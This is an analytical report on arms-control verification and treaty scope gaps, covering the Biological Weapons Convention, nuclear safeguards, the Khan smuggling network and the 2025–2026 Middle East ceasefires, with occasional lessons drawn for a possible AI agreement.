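Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and that some specialists increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible. The visits of January 1991 support these doubts, since trained experts went inside a weapons programme and could not prove what it was.

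Iraq, however, shows that inspectors can uncover a hidden programme if they can track supplies and keep coming back. United Nations inspectors began looking for biological weapons there in 1991, and for four years Iraq denied having made any. But the inspectors found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and its hospitals could have used only a small part of that. Iraq could not account for the rest, and in July 1995 it admitted mass-producing biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them a few weeks later, after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected. But the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and the inspectors' powers went far beyond anything in the 2001 draft.

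The same trade-off would arise in an AI agreement. A ban on training models for some harmful purpose would resemble Article I, because developers could not escape it by changing their methods, but an inspector in a data centre would have trouble determining what a model was being trained for. A count of chips or FLOP is more like the growth medium, because it does not show intent but can produce a discrepancy that someone has to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches. It bans chemicals by purpose and separately lists some of them to decide what states must declare and inspectors must check, so an unlisted chemical may escape routine inspection but is still covered by the ban.

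### Talks in 2025 and 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. That December, Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which lasted a single day.

In the February 2026 session, the delegations broadly agreed that the review conference due in 2027 should create another group to work on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others objected. Some wanted to include Article X, which promises access to peaceful biotechnology, and some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. A system confined to Articles I and II would not check the ban on transfers in Article III, including transfers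 to proxies.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session, delegations had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, including nearly all the paragraphs on what the verification group would discuss. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding". The remaining disputes include export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested. Guthrie thinks only a few delegations are holding up the package, and he names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so either country can block the package. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session* (2026).

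Even complete success there would produce only a forum for discussing verification. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would serve better, and Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. Negotiations under the protocol would be simpler because it has no equivalent of Article X, but it bans only the use of biological weapons. Governments would have a way to investigate attacks, but no new way to detect a programme like Biopreparat.

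President Trump surprised the other parties in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". American diplomats later invited other countries to join, and on 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the initiative at an event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

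The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by an observer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes an offer with little substance. The United States had submitted no working paper. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but he did not mention AI when he discussed verification in his last paragraph. Fluegel is more hopeful and argues that the parties should treat the speech as a political opening whatever its technical merits, though he concedes that AI cannot close the verification gap by itself.

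Fluegel is probably right that American interest is worth using, but the initiative does not address the main difficulty, which is that the BWC gives nobody the right to enter a suspicious laboratory. Software could search scientific papers and trade records for signs of a hidden programme, much as the inspectors in Iraq compared import records with hospital needs, but someone would then have to enter the laboratory. The United States refused to accept a right of entry in 2001 and has not offered one since.

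### How many agreements lack oversight

The BWC's weakness is common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They sorted them into four levels:

- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can check.
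- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, with no binding procedure.
- **No oversight:** the agreement provides for none of these.

The last group was the largest of the four, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. The researchers also count 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

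The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the published version does not explain how the team assigned borderline cases. Some of the classifications look doubtful. The team describes the 1970s to the 1990s as an era of independent inspection, but it includes the SALT agreements, which had no inspectors and relied on each side's own satellites, and the INF Treaty, whose inspectors worked for the two parties. One heading refers to 40 per cent of "all regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements, in which a minor regional accord counts as much as a treaty with 190 members.

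A lack of oversight also does not mean that an agreement failed. The earliest agreement in the data, the 1817 American and British deal to limit warships on the Great Lakes, has lasted for two centuries without inspectors. Both governments could easily see a warship on a lake, and neither had much reason to build one.

The BWC is not in the bottom group under these definitions, because its parties can consult one another and exchange voluntary reports, but nobody independently checks their compliance. The share of agreements without independent checks must therefore be higher than 40 per cent, though the researchers do not give the figure.

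## Nuclear safeguards: undeclared sites and a supply network across borders

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in effect since 1970, relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who work in most countries. Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme next door to buildings the inspectors checked. Later, a Pakistani scientist sold uranium enrichment equipment to three members of the treaty, partly through companies in countries where the trade was legal.

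### Who promised what

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), all of which tested a weapon before 1967. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Article II forbids every other party to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey of states' nuclear conduct, notes that Article II does not bind the five, so the United Kingdom can import key parts of its nuclear arsenal from the United States.

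India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. In states outside the treaty, the IAEA inspects only particular items. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the rules for these inspections, which date from the 1960s and cover nuclear material that a supplier sold on condition of inspection, material that the state volunteered, and whatever the state produces from either. Pakistan could therefore, without breaking any promise, accept inspectors at a reactor it had bought from Canada and keep them out of the enrichment plant it built itself at Kahuta.

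Non-nuclear members accept much broader checks. The IAEA's standard agreement of 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, applies checks to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including those "carried out under its control anywhere". A member that secretly enriched uranium would be in breach whether it did so at home or abroad.

The procedures covered less than was promised. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with measurements, cameras and seals to detect in time if the state diverts a "significant quantity", such as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Under the IAEA text, the agency is to ask for the minimum information it needs and concentrate on "strategic points" in the flow of material. In 1989 the IAEA still described the system as the verification of material at such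 points. *International Safeguards*, a set of university course notes, says the agreement did in principle allow special inspections at undeclared sites. Before 1991 the IAEA had never carried out one at such a site.

The 1972 agreement also lets a state take material out of safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. The state must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn, but inspectors learn nothing about the activity itself. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that consultations were continuing with states that plan nuclear propulsion for their navies.

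### Iraq's undeclared plants

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check its reactor fuel, which included highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union, and they accounted for all of it. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium. Their main method used calutrons, machines that use large electromagnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and later published much of the technology. Iraq then built two big calutron plants elsewhere, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and declared neither.

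After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In late June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military base, and the inspectors saw trucks leaving by another gate with parts of calutrons, machines used to enrich uranium. When the inspectors took photographs, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. It had enriched only a little uranium, to levels too low for a bomb. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors were checking, but the bombing of January 1991 stopped that work.

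Most of Iraq's nuclear secrecy violated its safeguards agreement, which required it to declare all its uranium, wherever it was. But Iraq could lawfully build the plant at Ash Sharqat without telling anyone, because the rules of the time required a state to hand over a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Ash Sharqat had not received any. In 1992 the IAEA's board closed this gap by asking for designs as soon as a government decides to build.

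An AI agreement could have the same problem if developers had to declare a data centre only when a large training run was about to start. Requiring developers to give notice when they order the chips or the power supply would allow more time to check.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must disclose its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every stage of that cycle from mines to waste, and its manufacture and export of nuclear equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal past enrichment because it leaves microscopic particles that survive cleaning, sometimes for years. A state can still restrict what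 inspectors see to protect secrets.

The agency has also changed how it decides where to look, using a method described in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Analysts work out every route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, including through a hypothetical secret plant. Outside experts have estimated standard working times for such a plant. Routes that would take two years or less get the most attention. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the current version of the method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. All 45 had accepted the protocol. The agency had not yet adapted the method for states without it, where the risk of a secret plant is harder to judge.

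Nuclear safeguards involve a lot of checking. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, about 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 2,800 satellite images.

By June 2026, 140 states had both the standard agreement and the protocol in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states and India have their own protocols, attached to narrower agreements, and the IAEA applies the protocol's measures in Taiwan under a non-governmental arrangement. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no protocol. After a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA must still satisfy itself that nothing is missing from the state's declarations. According to the EU, it had reached that conclusion for 75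 states and was still evaluating another 63.

The states that matter most are those with nuclear facilities and no protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts ten at the end of 2025:

| Signed, not in force | Not signed |
|---|---|
| Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Venezuela |

According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, Malaysia signed an additional protocol in November 2005, and Iran applied its own provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021.

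No state has to accept the protocol. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, reports that Brazil opposes making it the standard and that Russia insists it stay voluntary. Some governments argue that they owe no further concessions while the nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm. That is a fair complaint about the bargain, but keeping the protocol voluntary leaves a gap in coverage, because a state that wants to hide something can lawfully decline the inspections most likely to find it.

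Iran's case shows a problem that the protocol cannot fix. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its standard agreement over nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations, according to a later resolution (IAEA, 2026). Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A year later the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026). The IAEA estimated that before the attacks the stock had included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim US-Iranian accord that June required inspections, but an Iranian deputy minister said none were planned, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly,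 2026). Western governments were still pressing for access in November, according to Newsroom America.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment company and took centrifuge designs home. (A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter atoms.) After India's nuclear test of 1974, Pakistan put him in charge of enrichment at Kahuta, and he bought the equipment through middlemen in Europe. He later sold enrichment equipment through many of the same people.

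The fullest early account of the network comes from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), whose officers had questioned Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said they went through Dubai on an Iranian-owned ship, and an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash. Tahir had reasons to play down his own part, but Khan confessed in 2004 to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004).

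Libya wanted a whole enrichment plant. Its officials met Khan in Istanbul in 1997, and around 2001 he had uranium gas and some complete centrifuges flown to Libya from Pakistan. The rest had to come from many suppliers. Libya was to make some parts in a workshop with Spanish and Italian machines, and the middlemen sent Libyan technicians to Spain to learn how to use one of them. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes a system for running 1,000 centrifuges that was built in South Africa and that police found near Johannesburg before it was shipped.

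Tahir ordered other parts from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian firm with about 30 permanent staff, saying they were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, set up the machines and took back each drawing when the job was done, saying this protected trade secrets. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, and none of it was on a control list. From December 2002 to August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai, where Tahir repacked the goods for Libya. Smugglers of AI chips now use trading hubs in much the same way.

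On 4 October 2003, Italian and American officials searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the port of Taranto and seized five containers on their way to Libya. The containers held about 25,000 parts in boxes with SCOPE's logo, including enough casings for 2,208 centrifuges. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December.

The legality of each step depended on where it took place:

| Act | Place | Legal there at the time? |
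|---|---|---|
| Khan exported centrifuges and uranium | Pakistan | The NPT did not bind Pakistan. The president pardoned Khan in 2004, which suggests an offence under Pakistani law |
| SCOPE made the aluminium parts | Malaysia | Yes, by the police account |
| Traders received and reshipped the goods | Dubai | Largely, since the United Arab Emirates had no general export control law until 2007 |
| Engineers supplied equipment and know-how | Germany, Switzerland, South Africa | No. Courts in all three countries later convicted members of the network |
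| Governments bought the equipment | Iran, Libya, North Korea | No. Article II bound all three, North Korea until 2003 |

The buyers violated their commitments, while most of the sellers outside Europe and South Africa operated in a scope gap. For the NPT, it hardly matters whether Khan acted alone, as Pakistan has always maintained, or with his government's approval. Pakistan never joined the treaty, so his sales would not have violated it even if they counted as Pakistan's own acts.

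Malaysia's legal position is weaker than its police suggested. Article III of the NPT forbids parties to provide "especially designed or prepared" enrichment equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards apply to the material it processes, so the Inspector General of Police was wrong to argue that the treaty controls nuclear material but not equipment such as centrifuge parts. Malaysia's better defence is that the government provided nothing, and that a private firm made the parts without knowing their purpose. The Additional Protocol would also have covered at least some of the parts, contrary to what the police said, because its export list includes centrifuge casings and molecular pumps, and both were in the seized containers. If the protocol had been in force in Malaysia, the government would have had to report such exports, but only if it had recognised what they were. When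 the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear regulator, its experts could not identify them.

### Resolution 1540 and interdiction

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including Pakistan and the other states outside the NPT. Each state must outlaw attempts by private actors to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must enforce controls on exports, transshipment and brokering of related materials. This addressed the weakness that Khan had exploited, because every member state now had a duty to stop such suppliers.

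The resolution led to new laws. Pakistan passed an export control act in 2004, the Emirates in 2007, and Malaysia in 2010. Washington had sent an envoy to Malaysia six years earlier to press for stricter controls, according to Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested*. It is harder to establish whether these laws stop smuggling. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments and records which laws they have, but it cannot inspect or penalise anyone, and the existence of a law does not show that customs officers enforce it. A better law would not have helped SCOPE's managers either, if they really did not know what they were making. Export rules often require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a weapons use, and Tahir and Tinner took care that nobody at the factory knew or suspected one.

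The resolution also does not cover help from one government to another, because it defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and the following April the United States published evidence that it had been a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria called it an ordinary military site, cleared the rubble and let inspectors visit once. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria, an NPT party, had therefore violated its safeguards agreement, but the treaty did not cover any help that North Korea gave after leaving it in 2003. The IAEA has since renewed its efforts to inspect in Syria, according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria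 and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025).

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the So San, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. Five months later the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to support interdiction, which means stopping a shipment on its way. More than 100 governments have since endorsed it, though China has not. It is not a treaty and gives its members no new powers. They promise to use their existing laws to search suspicious cargoes. The United States also has separate agreements with Panama, Liberia and other states where many ships are registered, which speed up consent to board those ships.

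American officials have often cited the BBC China seizure as the initiative's great success, but John Wolf, the State Department's senior non-proliferation official at the time, later said that it came from an earlier, separate operation against Khan. It depended on intelligence from inside the network and on a German shipowner who agreed to divert the vessel. It may also have been incomplete. Tahir told the Malaysian police that aluminium castings for the Libyan workshop were on the same ship and got through, and that electrical equipment reached Libya through Dubai two weeks later. Governments publish few details of other interceptions and no count of the shipments they miss, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

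Scrutiny of the buyers has weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the mandate of the equivalent panel on Iran, according to a British statement carried by Newsroom America. The British government says the sanctions on Iran remain in force.

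## Ceasefires in the Red Sea, Iran and Lebanon: allies and armed groups left out

A ceasefire may rest on a few sentences from a mediator, unlike nuclear safeguards, which rest on long written agreements. The United States made two such ceasefires, one with the Houthis of Yemen in May 2025 and one with Iran in April 2026. Fighting involving allies continued after both, and the United States and Iran disagreed from the first day about whether the Iran ceasefire covered Lebanon.

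Ceasefires are a limited guide to long-term limits on weapons. They stop people from firing missiles but usually let them keep the missiles and build more. Launches are visible within minutes, so the verification problems central to the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention hardly arise. When one side's ally keeps firing, the other side also has to respond the same day. The INF Treaty lasted three decades with China outside it, partly because China's missiles hurt nobody while they stayed in their bases. A third country's AI training run would probably be more like those missiles, so an AI treaty with holdouts need not weaken as quickly as these truces did. The truces are more useful as evidence about whom an agreement binds and what happens when outsiders cannot read its text.

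### The US-Houthi truce of May 2025

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control Yemen's capital and much of its Red Sea coast. They began firing at Israel in October 2023, after the war in Gaza started, and began attacking merchant ships a month later. *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025), by the conflict-data group ACLED, counts at least 176 ships targeted and 155 strikes on Israeli territory. The United States bombed Yemen in two campaigns between January 2024 and May 2025.

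On 6 May 2025 President Trump told reporters that the Houthis had "capitulated" and promised not to blow up any more ships, and that the bombing would stop. According to ACLED, Oman, which had mediated, announced the terms a few hours later. The United States and the Houthis were to stop attacking each other in the Red Sea and in the Bab al-Mandab Strait at its southern end, and Oman specifically mentioned American ships. Oman said this would ensure freedom of navigation and the smooth flow of commercial shipping. Nobody published a signed agreement, and there may never have been one.

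The Houthis immediately said that the truce did not cover Israel. They kept firing missiles and drones at Israel, and Israel kept bombing Yemen. None of this broke the truce, because Israel was not a party and Oman's statement did not mention it. The United States had said it was bombing Yemen to protect shipping, so it could fairly say it had achieved its aim, even though its ally Israel was still under attack.

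The attacks on ships in July are harder to classify. On 6 July the Houthis attacked the Magic Seas, a bulk carrier, and a passing ship rescued everyone aboard. The next day they attacked the Eternity C. At least four of the 25 people on it died, and the Houthis held others for months. Both ships, which were Liberian-flagged and Greek-operated, sank. They were the first merchant ships the Houthis had attacked since late 2024.

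The Houthis could argue that they had promised to leave Americans alone and that neither ship was American. They said the companies involved traded with Israeli ports, and in May, after the truce, they had announced a ban on shipping to Haifa. Other ships in both fleets had in fact called at Israeli ports. The opposing argument is that the Houthis had agreed to leave commercial shipping alone, whatever a ship's flag or customers, and it relies on Oman's words about free navigation and Trump's account of the promise.

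The Houthi reading fits the wording better. Oman's remark about navigation describes a result the mediator expected and was probably not a separate promise. Trump's account is evidence of what the United States thought it had obtained, but the Houthis never confirmed it. The State Department condemned the attacks, but the United States did not resume bombing, which may mean that it did not consider the truce broken or only that it did not want another campaign. The truce therefore probably did not cover the sinkings, which is a scope gap relative to the aim of free shipping.

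ACLED found that only 17 per cent of the ships the Houthis attacked had publicly known ties to Israel, the United States or Britain. A truce that excludes "Israeli" shipping protects very few ships, because the Houthis decide which ones are Israeli.

Still, Oman's sentence does not support much legal analysis. Read strictly, it limited the whole truce to the Red Sea and the strait, which would have left the United States free to bomb Yemeni cities, but nobody understood it that way.

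### Did the April 2026 ceasefire cover Lebanon?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back, including at Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz by attacking ships. About a fifth of the world's traded oil normally passes through the strait. On 2 March Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports, fired rockets at Israel to avenge Khamenei. Israel responded with airstrikes and a ground invasion of southern Lebanon.

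Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire between the United States and Iran on 8 April. *Ceasefire is threatened as Israel expands Lebanon strikes* (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pakistan said fighting would pause in Lebanon too, and that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted this was part of the deal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, supported the ceasefire with Iran but said it did not cover Hezbollah. Trump said Lebanon was left out "because of Hezbollah".

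That same day the Israeli military struck more than 100 targets across Lebanon within ten minutes. The Council on Foreign Relations briefing *Confusion Mounts Over Iran War Ceasefire* (2026) cites the Lebanese health ministry's count of at least 203 dead and 1,000 wounded. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said shipping through the strait had halted because of the violations in Lebanon. Hezbollah fired at northern Israel, citing the same violations. The United States demanded that Iran reopen the strait, and Trump threatened to resume the war.

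Each side had a case. Pakistan had dealt with both governments, so it was best placed to know what they had agreed, although a mediator may tell one side more than the other has accepted. Iran had good reason to insist that the truce cover Lebanon, because it would have gained much less from one that let Israel keep attacking Hezbollah, its closest ally. But Israel had little reason to stop fighting Hezbollah, which had not said that it would abide by the ceasefire. One Hezbollah official said the group would stop firing only if Israel did.

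Without an agreed text, nobody can apply the test that separates a scope gap from a violation, and outsiders have not seen the deal's wording. If Pakistan was right that the deal covered Lebanon, the United States failed to deliver a promised halt there, and Iran closed the strait in response to a breach. If Trump was right that it did not, the Israeli strikes were outside the deal and Iran broke it by closing the strait.

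The documents that were published added to the confusion. Iran released its ten-point plan in two versions. The Farsi version included the phrase "acceptance of enrichment", which would let Iran keep enriching uranium, but the English version given to journalists did not. Trump, who had called the Iranian proposal workable, called the Farsi version fraudulent. Both governments told their publics that they had won.

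The vagueness probably also helped the two governments stop shooting at each other. A text that settled Lebanon, enrichment and the strait would have taken far longer to negotiate, and people were dying every day. But the governments had only postponed those arguments, and the one about Lebanon restarted within hours.

### Separate truces for Lebanon

Trump then tried to deal with Lebanon separately. Michigan Public's *A complex set of negotiations to end Israel's overlapping wars* (2026) reports that he asked Netanyahu to scale back the offensive because it threatened the deal with Iran. The United States hosted talks between Israel and the Lebanese government, and on 16 April Trump announced a ten-day truce starting the next day. In May the two governments extended it by 45 days, according to PBS News' *Israel and Lebanon agree to 45-day extension of ceasefire* (2026).

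Hezbollah, not the Lebanese government, was fighting Israel, and it did not say whether it accepted the truce, according to Deccan Herald's *What to know about the Israel-Lebanon ceasefire*. In late May, Israel was still demanding "freedom of military action" in Lebanon, according to Annahar's *U.S.-Iran deal nears as Israel pushes for freedom of military action* (2026). Lebanon's count of the dead rose from more than 1,500 on 8 April to more than 3,700 in mid-June. Some of those roughly 2,200 people died before the truce began, but the truce clearly did not stop the war.

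On 3 June Israel and Lebanon agreed to try again to implement a ceasefire, on the condition that Hezbollah stop all fire and remove all its operatives from the area south of the Litani river, according to Business Recorder's *Israel, Lebanon agree to implement ceasefire, boosting hopes for Iran deal*. Hezbollah rejected the agreement the next day, according to Scripps News' *Hezbollah rejects new ceasefire agreement as Israeli strikes kill 4 in Lebanon* (2026). The refusal is not surprising, because the terms required Hezbollah to leave territory where Israeli troops remained. The agreement covered the armed group that was fighting, but that group had no seat at the talks and could end the truce by ignoring it.

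Meanwhile Iran had made an end to the fighting in Lebanon one of its conditions for any deal with the United States.

### The June memorandum

On 14 June Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced that the United States and Iran had agreed to end the war "on all fronts, including in Lebanon". This time the United States agreed that Lebanon was covered, as a senior American official had said before the announcement, according to L'Orient Today's *US-Iran deal nears as nuclear dismantling outlined*.

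The text stayed secret for three more days. During that time Araghchi said the deal would require Israel to withdraw from Lebanon, a condition Israel had already rejected, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Iran also held the United States responsible for stopping Israeli attacks there, according to *Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

On 17 June an American official read the memorandum aloud to reporters, and the Lebanese news site Naharnet published a transcript, *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). The memorandum's 14 points do not mention an Israeli withdrawal. They refer only to "ensuring the territorial integrity and sovereignty of Lebanon". Publication therefore weakened Araghchi's claim but did not refute it, since a country with a foreign army in its south does not have territorial integrity in any ordinary sense.

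The opening words caused a bigger problem. In them, the United States, Iran "and their allies in the current war" declare the end of the war "by signing this MOU", but only American and Iranian leaders signed it. Naharnet's *US-Iran deal cites Lebanon's 'territorial integrity' but sidesteps explicit 'withdrawal'* (2026) notes that neither Israel nor Hezbollah was a party and that the Americans had shut Israel out of the negotiations. Netanyahu said that the deal did not bind his country and that Israeli troops would stay in southern Lebanon as long as necessary. He was legally right that the deal did not bind Israel, which had not accepted it.

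| | Did the April truce cover Lebanon? | Did the June memorandum? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | Yes, and Israel must withdraw |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | Israel is not bound |
| Hezbollah | Would stop only if Israel did | Would resist until Israel withdrew fully |

The United States' own promise is less clear. The memorandum's clearest commitment is that the two sides will not attack "each other", which, read narrowly, leaves out Lebanon. Iran could answer that a government that declares a war over on its ally's behalf must at least try to make that ally stop fighting. Iran's reading seems better, and Trump wrote on 18 June that he expected a "complete Ceasefire on all fronts" (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

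Point 13 also made the allies more important than the negotiators may have intended. Talks on a final deal, including the nuclear questions, would start only once the parties had begun to carry out several other points, including the end of the war on all fronts, and would continue only while they kept doing so. Israel and Hezbollah could therefore hold up the nuclear talks by fighting each other, although neither had signed anything.

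*Israel and Hezbollah renew ceasefire after U.S. and Iran call off talks* (Cunningham, Gambrell and Madhani, 2026) reports that on 19 June, two days after the signing, officials cancelled a meeting between the United States and Iran after intense fighting in southern Lebanon. Qatar and the United States then arranged a conditional ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. PBS News' *Israel and Hezbollah agree to a ceasefire* reports that Israel kept its forces in Lebanon and appeared to strike Hezbollah after the ceasefire began. Israel said it was avenging four soldiers killed in a Hezbollah attack.

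When the talks began in Switzerland on 21 June, Trump threatened to strike Iran over its support for Hezbollah, according to NOW Lebanon's *Iran and U.S. agree on ‘de-confliction cell’ for Lebanon after initial hiccups* (2026). He held Iran responsible for Hezbollah's actions, much as Iran held him responsible for Israel's. Paying and arming a group does not by itself make a state legally responsible for the group's attacks, but neither government was arguing about law. The "de-confliction cell" they agreed on was a sensible fix because it let them deal with incidents in Lebanon without calling off everything else.

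### How the memorandum failed, and where matters stand

The allies delayed the June deal, but the United States and Iran caused its collapse. In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. On 14 July it restored the naval blockade of Iranian oil exports that it had imposed in April and lifted in June, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says it will use all its tools* (2026). The memorandum covered both the strait and the blockade in detail, so these were disputes about compliance that wider coverage would not have prevented.

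Iran says the United States violated the deal soon after making it and that the deal never entered its implementation phase, according to Ynet's *Iran denies extending ceasefire with US, says agreement never entered implementation phase* (2026). The United States says Iran attacked shipping it had agreed to let through. In a later article, *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, Davenport (2026) concludes that both violated the ceasefire. That is probably fair, although point 5 required only Iran's "best efforts" to arrange safe passage, which gives Iran some room to argue. The 60 days allowed for a final deal ran out on 17 August with the two sides further apart than in June, according to Naharnet's *Clock is ticking for Iran and US* (2026).

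In early December 2026 the blockade is still in force. Trump said in November that the United States had "won" the war, while his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reported no progress in talks, according to Euronews' *Trump says US has ‘won’ Iran war as Rubio reports no progress* (2026). On 2 December Iran warned its Gulf neighbours not to help enforce the blockade, which it calls an act of aggression under a 1974 UN resolution, according to Press TV's *Iran warns Persian Gulf states against cooperating with US naval blockade* (2026). The resolution does list the blockade of a state's ports as aggression. The first blockade began five days after the April ceasefire, so the United States had in effect replaced bombing with another use of force. Nobody has published the ceasefire's terms, so it is unclear whether they allowed this.

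Lebanon is calmer than relations between Iran and the United States would suggest. In late June, Israel and the Lebanese government signed a 14-point framework agreement in Washington. Israel will withdraw only after verification that Hezbollah and other armed groups have disarmed, according to The Week's *Will the Israel–Lebanon framework agreement hold without Hezbollah at the table?* (2026). The Lebanese army is to take over in stages, starting with "pilot zones" along the Litani. Hezbollah, which calls itself "the resistance", was not at the talks and rejected the agreement, warning that "without the resistance, nothing will pass", according to i24NEWS's *Israel, Lebanon sign US-backed framework agreement tying IDF withdrawal to Hezbollah disarmament* (2026).

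American officials have since tried to keep this agreement separate from the dispute with Iran, as Alhurra's *U.S. bets Israel-Lebanon Deal Can Survive an Iran Breakdown* describes, with some success so far. Naharnet's *Israeli strikes target Tallousa, Aita al-Jabal and Hadatha-Harees* (2026) reported on 5 November that violence had fallen since June, although both governments were slow to carry out the agreement. By then Lebanon's count of the dead had passed 4,300. It had risen by about 600 since mid-June, compared with some 2,200 in the ten weeks before that.

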